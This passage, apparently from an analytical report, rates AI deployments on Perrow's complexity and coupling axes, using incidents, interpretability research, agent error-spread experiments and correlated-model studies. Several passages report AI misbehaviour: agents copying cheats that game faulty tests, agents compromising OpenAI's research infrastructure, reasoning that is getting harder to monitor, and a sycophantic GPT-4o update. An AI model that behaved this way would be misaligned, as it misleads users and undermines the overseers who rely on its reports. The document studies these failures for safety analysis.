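OpenAI did not say in this account what percentage of traffic was affected. It completed the rollout on April 25, so the update presumably reached everyone using GPT-4o in ChatGPT. ChatGPT as a whole had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The number who received a noticeably flattering answer is unknown.

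OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and by Sunday the company knew something was wrong. That night it changed the model's written instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Explaining the problem took longer than noticing it. On May 2, eight days after the rollout began, OpenAI still described its explanation as an early assessment.

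If that explanation is correct, the update is close to what Perrow meant by an unanticipated interaction. No single change had failed. The reward signals were controls that affected each other, and the test scores were indirect information, since OpenAI uses them as a proxy for how useful a model is. The update could also reasonably be called an ordinary mistake. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while without adding a test for it, and it released the update despite its testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Perrow didn't count avoidable accidents of that sort as normal accidents. But whether someone should have noticed the problem doesn't affect a complexity rating, which is about how the changes combined.

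### Anthropic's three faults

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made its Claude models give worse answers. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each needs its own adjustments. The table draws on InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) and Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

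| Fault | What went wrong | Models and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests went to servers configured for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4, August 5 to September 4 |
| Output corruption | A wrong setting on servers with Google chips caused errors as the model generated text | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, August 25 to 28; Sonnet 4, August 25 to September 2 |
| Compiler bug | Software that translates the model's code for Google chips mishandled the step that picks out the likeliest next words | Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks |

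The routing error affected only a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to the load balancer, the software that spreads requests across servers, sent many more short conversations to the wrong servers. The error peaked at 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on August 31. Educative's *What went wrong with Claude?* explains that a conversation usually stayed on the server where it started, so an affected user could get poor answers throughout. InfoQ gives no percentages for the other two faults.

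Users reported different symptoms depending on which model and chips had handled their requests. Some saw odd characters or broken code, and others saw worse answers than usual. Anthropic said the mix of reports "didn't point to any single cause". People online speculated that the company was deliberately throttling the models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

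Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, according to the company's postmortem (quoted in Willison 2025, *Anthropic*). These recoveries can hide a fault, just as automatic cooling hides an overheating part in Perrow's example. Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by restricting engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

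Anthropic opened an incident in early September, about a month after the routing error began. On September 9 it announced that it had found and fixed two bugs and was still looking into reports about Opus 4.1. It had identified the root causes by September 12, which was 38 days after the first fault appeared. On September 17 it published an explanation that listed three root causes.

The three faults were independent of one another. Their number doesn't make this a system accident, and concluding that it does would repeat the component-counting error. They are mostly an example of indirect information, because three fairly ordinary component failures produced one confusing set of complaints. The clearest unplanned interaction was between the routing error and the load-balancer change, which turned a small fault into a much larger one.

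Another Anthropic case, from spring 2026, fits Perrow's concept better. It involved Claude Code, an agent rather than a chat service, which normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that the model can take account of why it made each edit. On March 26, Anthropic introduced a feature meant to clear old reasoning once when someone resumed a session that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn. The agent kept working without most of the record of its decisions, and users complained that it was forgetful and chose odd tools. Other users complained that their usage limits ran out too quickly, which Anthropic believes the same bug caused.

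The bug arose from an interaction between Claude Code's handling of past text, Anthropic's API and the model's extended reasoning. It passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce, and staff took more than a week to find the cause. Two other changes in the same period, the new default for how long the model reasons and the limit on response length, affected different users on different dates, so the decline again looked broad and inconsistent.

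Perrow's definition depends on what designers can anticipate, and better tools may make such interactions easier to foresee. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code and the related code, the newer Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not.

### Whether interpretability makes a deployment more linear

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a model. If they succeed, the "black box" argument will be much weaker. The recent debate concerns neurons, the small units in a network that each produce a number in response to the input. Researchers had long believed that most neurons mix unrelated concepts and so are hard to study one by one. In a 2023 project, OpenAI researchers found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by their most generous measure.

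In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons are mostly understandable after all. Cammarata, who had started the OpenAI project and works at the interpretability company Goodfire, treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. In Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90 percent of these units had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the audits behind these figures preliminary and says the results depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. The methods also differ from those used in 2023, so the change from 1.7 to 90 percent doesn't directly measure progress.

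Other research supports this. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in another open model. Given a description, a second model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons contribute to a model's output, as part of Anthropic's fellows programme. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron makes the same contribution, the name "John", in two unrelated situations, for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper.

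Understanding of individual neurons is improving, but how far this extends to whole models is less certain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Someone trying to follow a single step in the largest model therefore has many more active parts to consider.

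Knowing what each neuron does also doesn't reveal how neurons affect each other. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain that two understandable components can be strongly connected even if they are never active together in ordinary text. A researcher who reads the connections like a wiring diagram could mistake such a connection for a working part of the model. The opposite worry is that a model does things on unusual text that it never does on ordinary text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) wants researchers to test neuron explanations on gibberish, unfamiliar patterns and malicious prompts. Such tests are important for preventing accidents because unplanned interactions are most likely in situations that nobody tested.

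Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before answering, but this source of information is getting worse. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has moved away from trying to understand models completely and toward more immediate safety work, such as monitoring a model's internal activity directly. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

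Being able to explain the model completely would make a deployment only somewhat more linear. Suppose the retailer's engineers could explain every neuron in the operations agent's model. They would understand the agent better, and if they monitored the neurons while it worked, they would have more direct information about it. The other six marks of interactive complexity would barely change. The agent would still take in customers' text alongside its instructions and edit a website and a database that depend on each other.

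Knowledge of neurons would not have revealed Anthropic's 2025 faults either, since those were in routing, a server setting and a compiler, but it might have helped with the GPT-4o update. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons can help an auditor discover hidden behaviour that further training has added to a model. OpenAI could perhaps have used a similar method to check whether the update had strengthened neurons associated with flattery, if somebody had thought to look for it.

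## Rating coupling in agents chained to tools, and whether it is tightening

OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update before it had fully explained the problem because an older version of the model was still available. Coupling, the vertical axis of Perrow's chart, concerns how much room a system leaves for this kind of recovery. The patient-safety note on *Normal Accidents* describes tightly coupled processes as "intrinsically time-dependent", so a rater mostly has to find out how long people have to act after a failure and what they can still do in that time.

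Many products that use agents link steps into an agent chain, in which each step's output becomes the next step's input. The retailer's operations agent, for example, reads an error report, edits the code, runs the tests, releases the new version and updates the order database. A chain that can stop for a day between any two steps has plenty of slack, so linking steps this way does not by itself make a system tightly coupled.

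### Ratings on the six marks

Like the ratings for complexity, these are judgments.

| Mark of tight coupling | Drafting assistant | Operations agent |
|---|---|---|
| No delays | Loose: a letter can usually wait until tomorrow | Medium: engineers can pause the agent, but the shop keeps taking orders |
| Fixed sequences | Loose: the worker can write the letters in any order | Medium: database changes have to match the version of the code that is live |
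| One method | Loose: she can type the letter herself or telephone the customer | Medium: engineers can make the changes by hand, but more slowly |
| Little slack | Loose: a short delay costs the office little | Tight: the agent makes more changes than the engineers have time to read |
| Buffers only if designed in | Loose: she has to open a draft in order to send it | Tight: tests, approvals and backups exist only where the retailer has set them up |
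| Substitutes only if designed in | Loose: a colleague or an old letter will do | Medium: engineers can take over if they still know the system and have access to it |

The drafting assistant is loosely coupled by every criterion because nothing happens until the worker picks up the draft. Her reading of the draft is a buffer, though nobody designed it as one. If the office tripled the number of letters she handles, she would have a third of the time for each, and the buffer would shrink without any change to the software.

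The operations agent belongs above the middle of the chart but well below a nuclear plant. An engineer can stop the agent in seconds, whereas a reactor core keeps producing heat after shutdown. The shop is harder to stop, because customers keep ordering and the warehouse keeps packing, and both rely on whatever the agent last wrote to the database. Most of the agent's coupling therefore comes from the systems it changes. The same agent working on a copy of the website, with no link to live orders, would be loosely coupled by nearly every criterion.

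### A time ratio

Six ratings are hard to compare between products. One rough aid is the time people need to notice and stop an error, divided by the time the error takes to cause irreversible damage. A ratio above 1 means the damage happens before people can stop the error. This ratio is not part of Perrow's theory, and nobody has validated it. All the times in the table are invented.

| Error | Time to notice and stop it | Time to reach something irreversible | Ratio |
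|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant: a wrong date, which the worker spots | 10 minutes, while she reads the draft | 5 hours, when the post leaves | 0.03 |
| Drafting assistant: wrong refund terms, which she overlooks | 10 days, when a customer complains | 30 days, when customers lose the right to return goods | 0.33 |
| Operations agent: faulty website code | 20 minutes, for a test to fail and an engineer to cancel the release | 60 minutes, the time new code waits on a test copy | 0.33 |
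| Operations agent: wrong refunds in the order database | 30 minutes, for an alert to go off and an engineer to respond | 5 minutes, when the payment provider sends the next batch | 6 |

In the last row, the 6 means that six batches of wrong refunds go out before anyone stops the agent. At night the engineer might need three hours, which would raise the ratio to 36.

The operations agent has a ratio of 0.33 on one route and 6 on another, and averaging them would hide the dangerous one. It makes more sense to report the worst plausible route, using response times from a bad night. The rater also has to decide what counts as irreversible. Some customers will return a mistaken refund if the retailer asks, so a rater could reasonably put the point of no return later than the table does.

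The ratio reflects interactive complexity as well as coupling, because complexity partly determines how long it takes to notice an error, as it did with Anthropic's three faults in 2025. The time it takes to reach something irreversible is closer to what Perrow meant by coupling.

In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) propose a related quantity, contagion velocity, which is the time an error takes to reach half the agents in a group. They have not yet measured it, and it does not include how fast people respond.

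### The arithmetic of chains

A common argument for calling agents tightly coupled is that small error rates compound over a long chain. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90 percent for 10 steps, 37 percent for 100 and 0.004 percent for 1,000.

Checks change these figures a great deal. Suppose a check after each step catches nine errors in ten, the system repairs every error it catches, and the check never spoils a correct step. The error rate per step then falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and all 100 steps succeed about 90 percent of the time. A chain with the check can run ten times as long as one without it and have roughly the same chance of success.

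The formula may seem to require that the steps be independent, which they rarely are. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, show that it needs less than that. If each step is correct with a probability of at least *p* whenever all earlier steps were correct, then *n* steps are all correct with a probability of at least *p* to the power *n*. They use this to work out how far apart checks can be. If the steps between two checks should all be correct with a probability of at least τ, the longest allowable stretch is

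L* = ln τ / ln p, rounded down.

With 95 percent reliability per step (*p*) and a target of 50 percent (τ), this gives 13 steps. With 99 percent reliability and a target of 90 percent, it gives 10.

Li and colleagues cite experiments in which earlier mistakes made later steps less reliable in models that did not reason before answering, while Qwen3 with reasoning switched on stayed fairly stable up to the hundredth turn. They also point out that asking a model to reconsider its work can make it replace correct answers with wrong ones, so the assumption above that checking does no harm is optimistic.

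Still, the simple model of a constant error rate per minute fits at least one set of measurements fairly well. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI system from early 2025, completed half of the tasks that take a skilled person about 55 minutes and 80 percent of those that take about 20 minutes. With a constant error rate, the longer time should be about 3.1 times the shorter one, and the estimates give a ratio of about 2.8.

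But compounding measures how often components fail, and a chain can have many such failures without being tightly coupled. Li and colleagues give an example, though they use it for a different purpose. In a chain of 100 steps, each 95 percent reliable, the chance that every step is correct is only 0.6 percent. Yet with a single check at the end that repairs 99 percent of faulty results, the risk of a wrong final result is at most about 1 percent. If checks come every 13 steps instead, the risk that at least one of the eight lets an error through is as high as 3.8 percent.

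Those two risks refer to different events, and a real check would probably be less reliable after 100 steps of accumulated mistakes than after 13. But if a chain's results can wait, one good check at the end may well be enough. If step 40 pays out money, a check after step 100 comes too late to stop the payment. Li and colleagues recommend a check before every irreversible action, in addition to regular ones.

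Two chains with the same 37 percent chance of a clean run can therefore belong at opposite ends of the coupling axis. An agent that compiles a market summary overnight can pause, retry a failed step or start again in the morning. The operations agent can do the same with its code, but retrying won't reverse a refund it has issued.

### Experiments on errors that spread between agents

The arithmetic treats each step as either right or wrong. When several agents work together, one agent can also build on another's error, and researchers have measured how far such errors spread.

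In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a single error in teams of agents they built with six popular software frameworks. The error, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, was in the first agent's written instructions. They counted an agent as infected if its output repeated or relied on the notice rather than rejecting it. In five of the six frameworks, the error reached every agent, even in teams that included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent.

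How fast the error spread depended on which agents read whose messages. In chains, it advanced one agent at a time. In star-shaped teams, where a manager agent passes messages to workers, it spread to all the workers as soon as the manager adopted it. In teams where all the agents read each other's messages, it reached almost every agent within three message steps.

The starting point mattered just as much in the star-shaped teams. An error planted in the manager infected 100 percent of the team in both CrewAI and LangGraph, while an error planted in a worker infected 15.9 percent and 9.7 percent respectively. Such a team is tightly coupled at its centre and fairly loosely coupled at its edges, so a rating based on what happens when one worker fails would greatly understate its coupling.

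Xie and colleagues also fitted a model that resembles those used for epidemics. In each round, an agent that reads an infected agent adopts the error with probability β, and an infected agent drops the error with probability δ. An error in one agent tends to grow at first if

βρ > δ,

where ρ is a number that rises with how densely the agents are connected. For five agents that all read each other, ρ is 4. In decentralised teams, the best fit was a β of 0.37 and a δ of 0.025. With five agents, the left side would then be 1.48, about 59 times the right.

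δ is the most useful of these numbers for rating coupling because it measures how readily the team recovers by itself. It was 0.025 or lower in all four arrangements, so agents almost never dropped the error once they had adopted it. However, the condition can be misleading for a strictly one-way chain. There, ρ is zero, which suggests that the error won't grow, but it can still pass from the first agent to the last.

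Later corrections also had more work to undo. On average, a correction at message step 2 came after 1 round of work based on the error, and a correction at step 6 came after 3.9 rounds. This rise was more or less inevitable because the measure counts faulty rounds before the correction, and it does not show that late corrections fail more often.

The finding that one error usually spreads to every agent is probably too pessimistic for ordinary deployments. The false notice looked reasonable and was in the system-level instructions, which developers train models to follow. An agent that adopts a false notice also doesn't necessarily do damage. The experiment measured speed in messages, which can't be used in the time ratio without knowing how long a message takes. When Xie and colleagues added software that checked individual claims before passing them on, it kept the final result free of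 the error in at least 89 percent of runs. In Perrow's terms, this software is a buffer that had to be designed into the system.

An earlier study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), examined failures that no one had planted, using 1,642 traces (records of complete runs) from seven frameworks. It sorted them into 14 types, covering system design, coordination between agents and the checking of results. Between 41 and 86.7 percent of runs failed, depending on the framework. Adding a verification step improved success by 15.6 percent.

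The models in that study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, are now far behind the best ones, so the failure rates are out of date, though the types of failure may still apply. The study is also better evidence of unreliability than of tight coupling, because a researcher can rerun a benchmark task when an agent team fails it.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways errors can grow inside an organisation's own team of agents. In a cascading reliability failure, agents pass on and reinforce each other's mistakes. In conformity bias, agents go along with an error instead of evaluating it independently, so a second agent is less of a buffer than it seems.

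*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested something close to conformity bias in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fool the test and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated.

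In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code submissions, each of which an automatic system had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated as well, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to copy, 33 percent cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

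The results on undoing an acceptance bear most directly on coupling:

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An accepted cheat | 96 percent |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68 percent |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed, and rejected in 171 of 172 cases | 34 percent |
| An unlabelled cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 20 percent |
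| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82 percent |

The rows come from three experiments, so small differences between them mean little. But reversing a decision clearly did not return the agents to where they had started. Restoring the old version of a program undoes the change to the code, but the agents may still see the bad example.

Starting again with a new agent worked better. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first problem came with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 percent cheated, close to that baseline. Agents are much easier to replace than reactor operators, which is a source of slack.

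Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11 percent in the first round after the cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the same networks cheated, despite the planted cheater.

These results come mostly from one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Other OpenAI models and two open models also copied accepted cheats, but Claude Opus 5.5 did not, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. An analyst therefore can't apply the 94 percent to the retailer's agent without testing the model it runs on. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, which is only one kind of opportunity to cheat.

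### Whether coupling is tightening

No one has measured coupling itself over time, but several companies have published figures on how much agents do without people. The most detailed are in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code and about a million tool calls by customers' agents. For the autumn of 2026, the best figures come from OpenAI's own researchers, in two posts with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), one from September and one from November.

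| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Time Claude Code works without stopping, longest 0.1 percent of turns | Under 25 minutes, late September 2025 | Over 45 minutes, early January 2026 |
| The same, median turn | 40 to 55 seconds throughout | About 45 seconds |
| Times Anthropic's own staff intervened per Claude Code session | 5.4, August 2025 | 3.3, December 2025 |
| Agent working time per unit of human working time in OpenAI's research organisation | Below 1, before June 2026 | 3.1, mid-August 2026 |
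| Research tasks of two to four hours that OpenAI's agents finished unaided | 23 percent, March 2026 | 46 percent, October 2026 |

Nearly every row that changed moved toward fewer human interruptions, but the change in Claude Code was uneven. Its longest turns nearly doubled in length while the typical turn stayed under a minute, and the longest turns then shortened somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic thinks they may have shortened because the number of users doubled and people came back from their holidays to more tightly defined work.

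At a ratio of 3.1, a researcher who spent all day watching agents would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. Researchers have other things to do, so most of that work must go ahead without anyone watching closely.

The 46 percent figure is a success rate, and a task that an agent finishes alone may still go to a person for review before anything depends on it. The rate also varies a lot by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running models. According to OpenAI's September figures, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, though those figures cover the preceding six months, when the agents were weaker.

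Approval in advance is the measure closest to Perrow's idea of delay. By default, Claude Code pauses for the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched this off completely in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. The rate rises with experience, but may not rise over time. If many new users join, the overall rate could fall even while each user grows more trusting.

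Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns versus 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic interprets the combination as a different style of supervision, in which people let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That seems right, but the two styles are not equally safe. Approval comes before an action and interruption usually comes after it, so supervising by interruption works well for a code edit but badly for a payment.

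Irreversible actions made up only 0.8 percent of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. If they were spread evenly, a chain of 100 calls would have about a 55 percent chance of including at least one. They probably cluster in a few products, in which case most chains would have none and some would have many. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73 percent of calls, with 67 percent on the most complex tasks and 87 percent on the simplest. Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls and could not see everything that its customers' software did with them.

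Models also write a growing amount of the software that other systems run on. Li and colleagues cite Google's statement that AI generates 75 percent of its new code and that engineers approve it. Their approval is still a buffer, but its value depends on how carefully they read the code, and they have much more to read than before. A high share of AI-written code is therefore only weak evidence of tighter coupling.

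Mistakes are also easier to undo in software than in almost any other field. Version control keeps every earlier state of the code, so engineers can compare versions and find one that worked. Rollback puts an earlier version back into service, often within minutes. Isolated test environments let an agent make mistakes on a copy that customers never see. For the operations agent, these tools account for the ratio of 0.33 on website code. They help much less with the order database, because restoring last night's copy would also erase today's genuine orders and could not recover money that has already left the account.

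AI developers have some slack in their own work, even though the field moves fast. In July 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on its Astra model. Computing power for Astra experiments fell by 59 percent in a week, and increased work on other models offset about 85 percent of that drop. A company that can stop a process for two weeks and quickly reassign the equipment is loosely coupled in that part of its work, which fits Perrow's placement of research and development firms.

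Cost and better models could still push coupling upward. Every pause for approval takes somebody's time, and Perrow noted in *Accidents, Normal* that tight coupling can be the most economical way to run a process. His example was Canadian reactors, which were reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. Better models add to this pressure because waiting for a person seems more wasteful when the agent is usually right. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR assessment of public models, finds that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure, so a company may struggle to tell when dropping a check is justified.

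Agents are also moving beyond software, which accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, calls software engineering something of an exception, because programs can check the results and errors surface quickly. In law, a qualified person has to check the work. In long-term planning, nobody can be sure that a plan was the best one, and early errors affect every later step.

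On this evidence, coupling is tightening in the minority of deployments where experienced users let agents act for long stretches on live systems. The typical session has barely changed. The same habits will carry more risk in finance, medicine or customer service, where a user who skips the approval step often can't restore an earlier version.

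## Shared models as common dependencies

The third candidate for Perrow's chart is a shared model. Unlike an agent chain, which links steps inside one deployment, a shared model links thousands of deployments that may have nothing else in common.

A shared model affects both axes, since *Accidents, Normal* lists common-mode connections under complexity and a lack of ready substitutes mainly under coupling. Suppose the retailer's operations agent issues a wrong refund, and the payment provider uses another AI product to catch suspicious payments. If both products run on the same model, the weakness that caused the mistake may also keep the second product from catching it. Neither firm would find this connection on a diagram of its own system, so it counts toward complexity. Coupling depends on how the two firms can respond, for example by switching to another model or handing the work to staff.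 As more firms adopt one model and give up their older methods, a whole economy can move to the right and upward on the chart, even if each product stays much the same.

A shared model can fail its users in two ways. It may stop answering, which everyone notices quickly and which leaves only a backlog of work once service returns. Or it may keep answering with a fault in its behaviour, which can appear in every product at once. Because the products keep running, each firm may blame its own software. Anthropic needed 38 days to identify the causes of its three faults in 2025, even though it could compare complaints from many products and its customers could not.

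Both are common-mode failures, in which several parts fail at once because they depend on the same thing. But a second provider helps much more with the first than with the second, because a firm won't switch until it notices a fault, and the rival's model may make the same mistake.

### The beta-factor model

Suppose the retailer has three AI checkers review every code change, and each misses 5 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, all three will miss 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125 percent of errors, or one in 8,000.

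Now suppose half of each checker's misses come from a shared cause, such as a weakness in the model they all run on. All three then miss the same 2.5 percent of errors. Their other misses rarely coincide, so in total about one error in 40 gets past all three, 200 times as many as before.

In general, if each checker misses a share *p* of errors and a fraction β of those misses has a common cause, the share that all three miss is roughly

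βp + ((1 − β)p)³.

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Errors that all three miss | Compared with independent checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0125 percent | the same |
| 1 percent | 0.06 percent | 5 times as many |
| 10 percent | 0.5 percent | 41 times as many |
| 50 percent | 2.5 percent | 200 times as many |

Even a small common cause of failure can outweigh the benefit of adding checkers. If three independent checkers each miss 5 percent of errors, all three miss the same error only one time in 8,000, and a fourth would reduce that to one in 160,000. But if half of each checker's misses have a cause they all share, about 2.5 percent of errors get past all of them, even with the fourth.

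The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975 for equipment failures, splits each component's failure rate into an independent part and a common part. β is the common part divided by the total. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is still the default model of common-cause failures in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems.

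The model makes three strong assumptions: the components are identical and fail at the same rate, a common cause always disables all of them, and their remaining failures are independent. All three may be false for AI checkers. Rival AI models have different error rates, for instance, and an ambiguous instruction might mislead two of them but not a third.

A β of one half is also very high by hardware standards. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, describes a checklist in IEC 61508 that gives values between 0.5 and 10 percent, depending on the equipment. An older checklist gives values up to 30 percent for the worst designs. Such checklists rely heavily on expert judgment, and Rausand and Lundteigen find the scores in IEC 61508 somewhat arbitrary. For language models, researchers have measured the overlap in errors directly.

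### Monoculture without a shock

Before those measurements, the case against relying on one algorithm was mostly theoretical. Writers on computer security had compared shared software to a field planted with a single crop, which one disease can destroy. By that analogy, a shared algorithm does better than a mixture in normal times and much worse in a crisis. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a shared algorithm can do harm in normal times too.

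In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use an algorithm from a single vendor. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

If both firms use the algorithm, the second one to hire has to accept the algorithm's second choice. If they use separate evaluators, the two rankings may disagree about who is best, and the second firm can then hire its own first choice. Under conditions that several standard models of ranking errors satisfy, an independent ranking helps the second firm more than a small gain in accuracy does. Each firm still does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. So both adopt it, and both end up with worse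 hires on average than if they had kept their evaluators.

The result holds only when the algorithm's advantage over people is fairly small. A perfect algorithm would give the firms the two best candidates, with no loss. Nothing in the model resembles an accident. The result shows that reliance on one algorithm can lower the quality of decisions across an economy, but it provides little evidence about complexity or coupling, Perrow's two dimensions.

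Other theorists are less worried. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how bad the outcome can get in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves open whether this holds in other models of the problem.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. The figure would have been 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked applicants by lottery, and 75 percent if they had all used the same ranking. Using a mixture of models therefore avoided most of the exclusion that a single ranking would have caused. Some of the remaining exclusion may have been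 fair, since 20 perfect recruiters would also turn down the same people.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim and colleagues also examined wrong answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. On the other, with 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed, which suggests that progress alone won't make models' errors more independent.

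Models can agree on a wrong answer simply because it is tempting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time, often for this reason. When several models are used as checkers, how often they fail on the same question matters more than whether they choose the same wrong answer.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for two checkers. If each misses a share *p* of errors and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

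p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two checkers each miss 5 percent of errors independently, they both miss 0.25 percent. That rises to 1.5 percent at a correlation of 0.26 and almost 2 percent at 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues found these average correlations between open models from different families and from the same family, respectively, when they had the models judge true and false statements and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity.

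Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but hardly reduced the shared mistakes. Two models from the same family both accepted a false statement 9.8 percent of the time, compared with 8.9 percent for two models from different families. With another method of reading the models' internal activity, the rate was slightly higher across families than within them. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than whether they came from the same family. A firm that replaces one of two good checkers with a weaker one from another company may therefore gain nothing.

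Two checkers would need a correlation of about 0.49 to match the example in which half of the misses have a common cause. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found average correlations of 0.46 and 0.38 among 15 models on two sets of questions, so a β of one half is high but not absurd for language models. However, these models erred far more than 5 percent of the time, and nobody knows whether the correlations would be the same for rare errors.

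Chen proves that correlations between pairs of models also don't determine how often a larger group fails together. Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all of the models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1 percent. The format of the questions made a large difference. When Chen asked 79 science questions without answer options, all the models failed on 10 of them, but with options, every question got a correct answer from at least one model. When a large group chooses from only a few options, at least one model is likely to guess correctly. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate shared failures in real work, where nobody supplies the options.

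When every model gets a question wrong, the question may be hard or the models may share a defect. Kohli (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Differences in difficulty, measured by how much the people disagreed, explained only about 7 percent of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

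Kohli converts the average correlation φ between *k* judges into an equivalent number of independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

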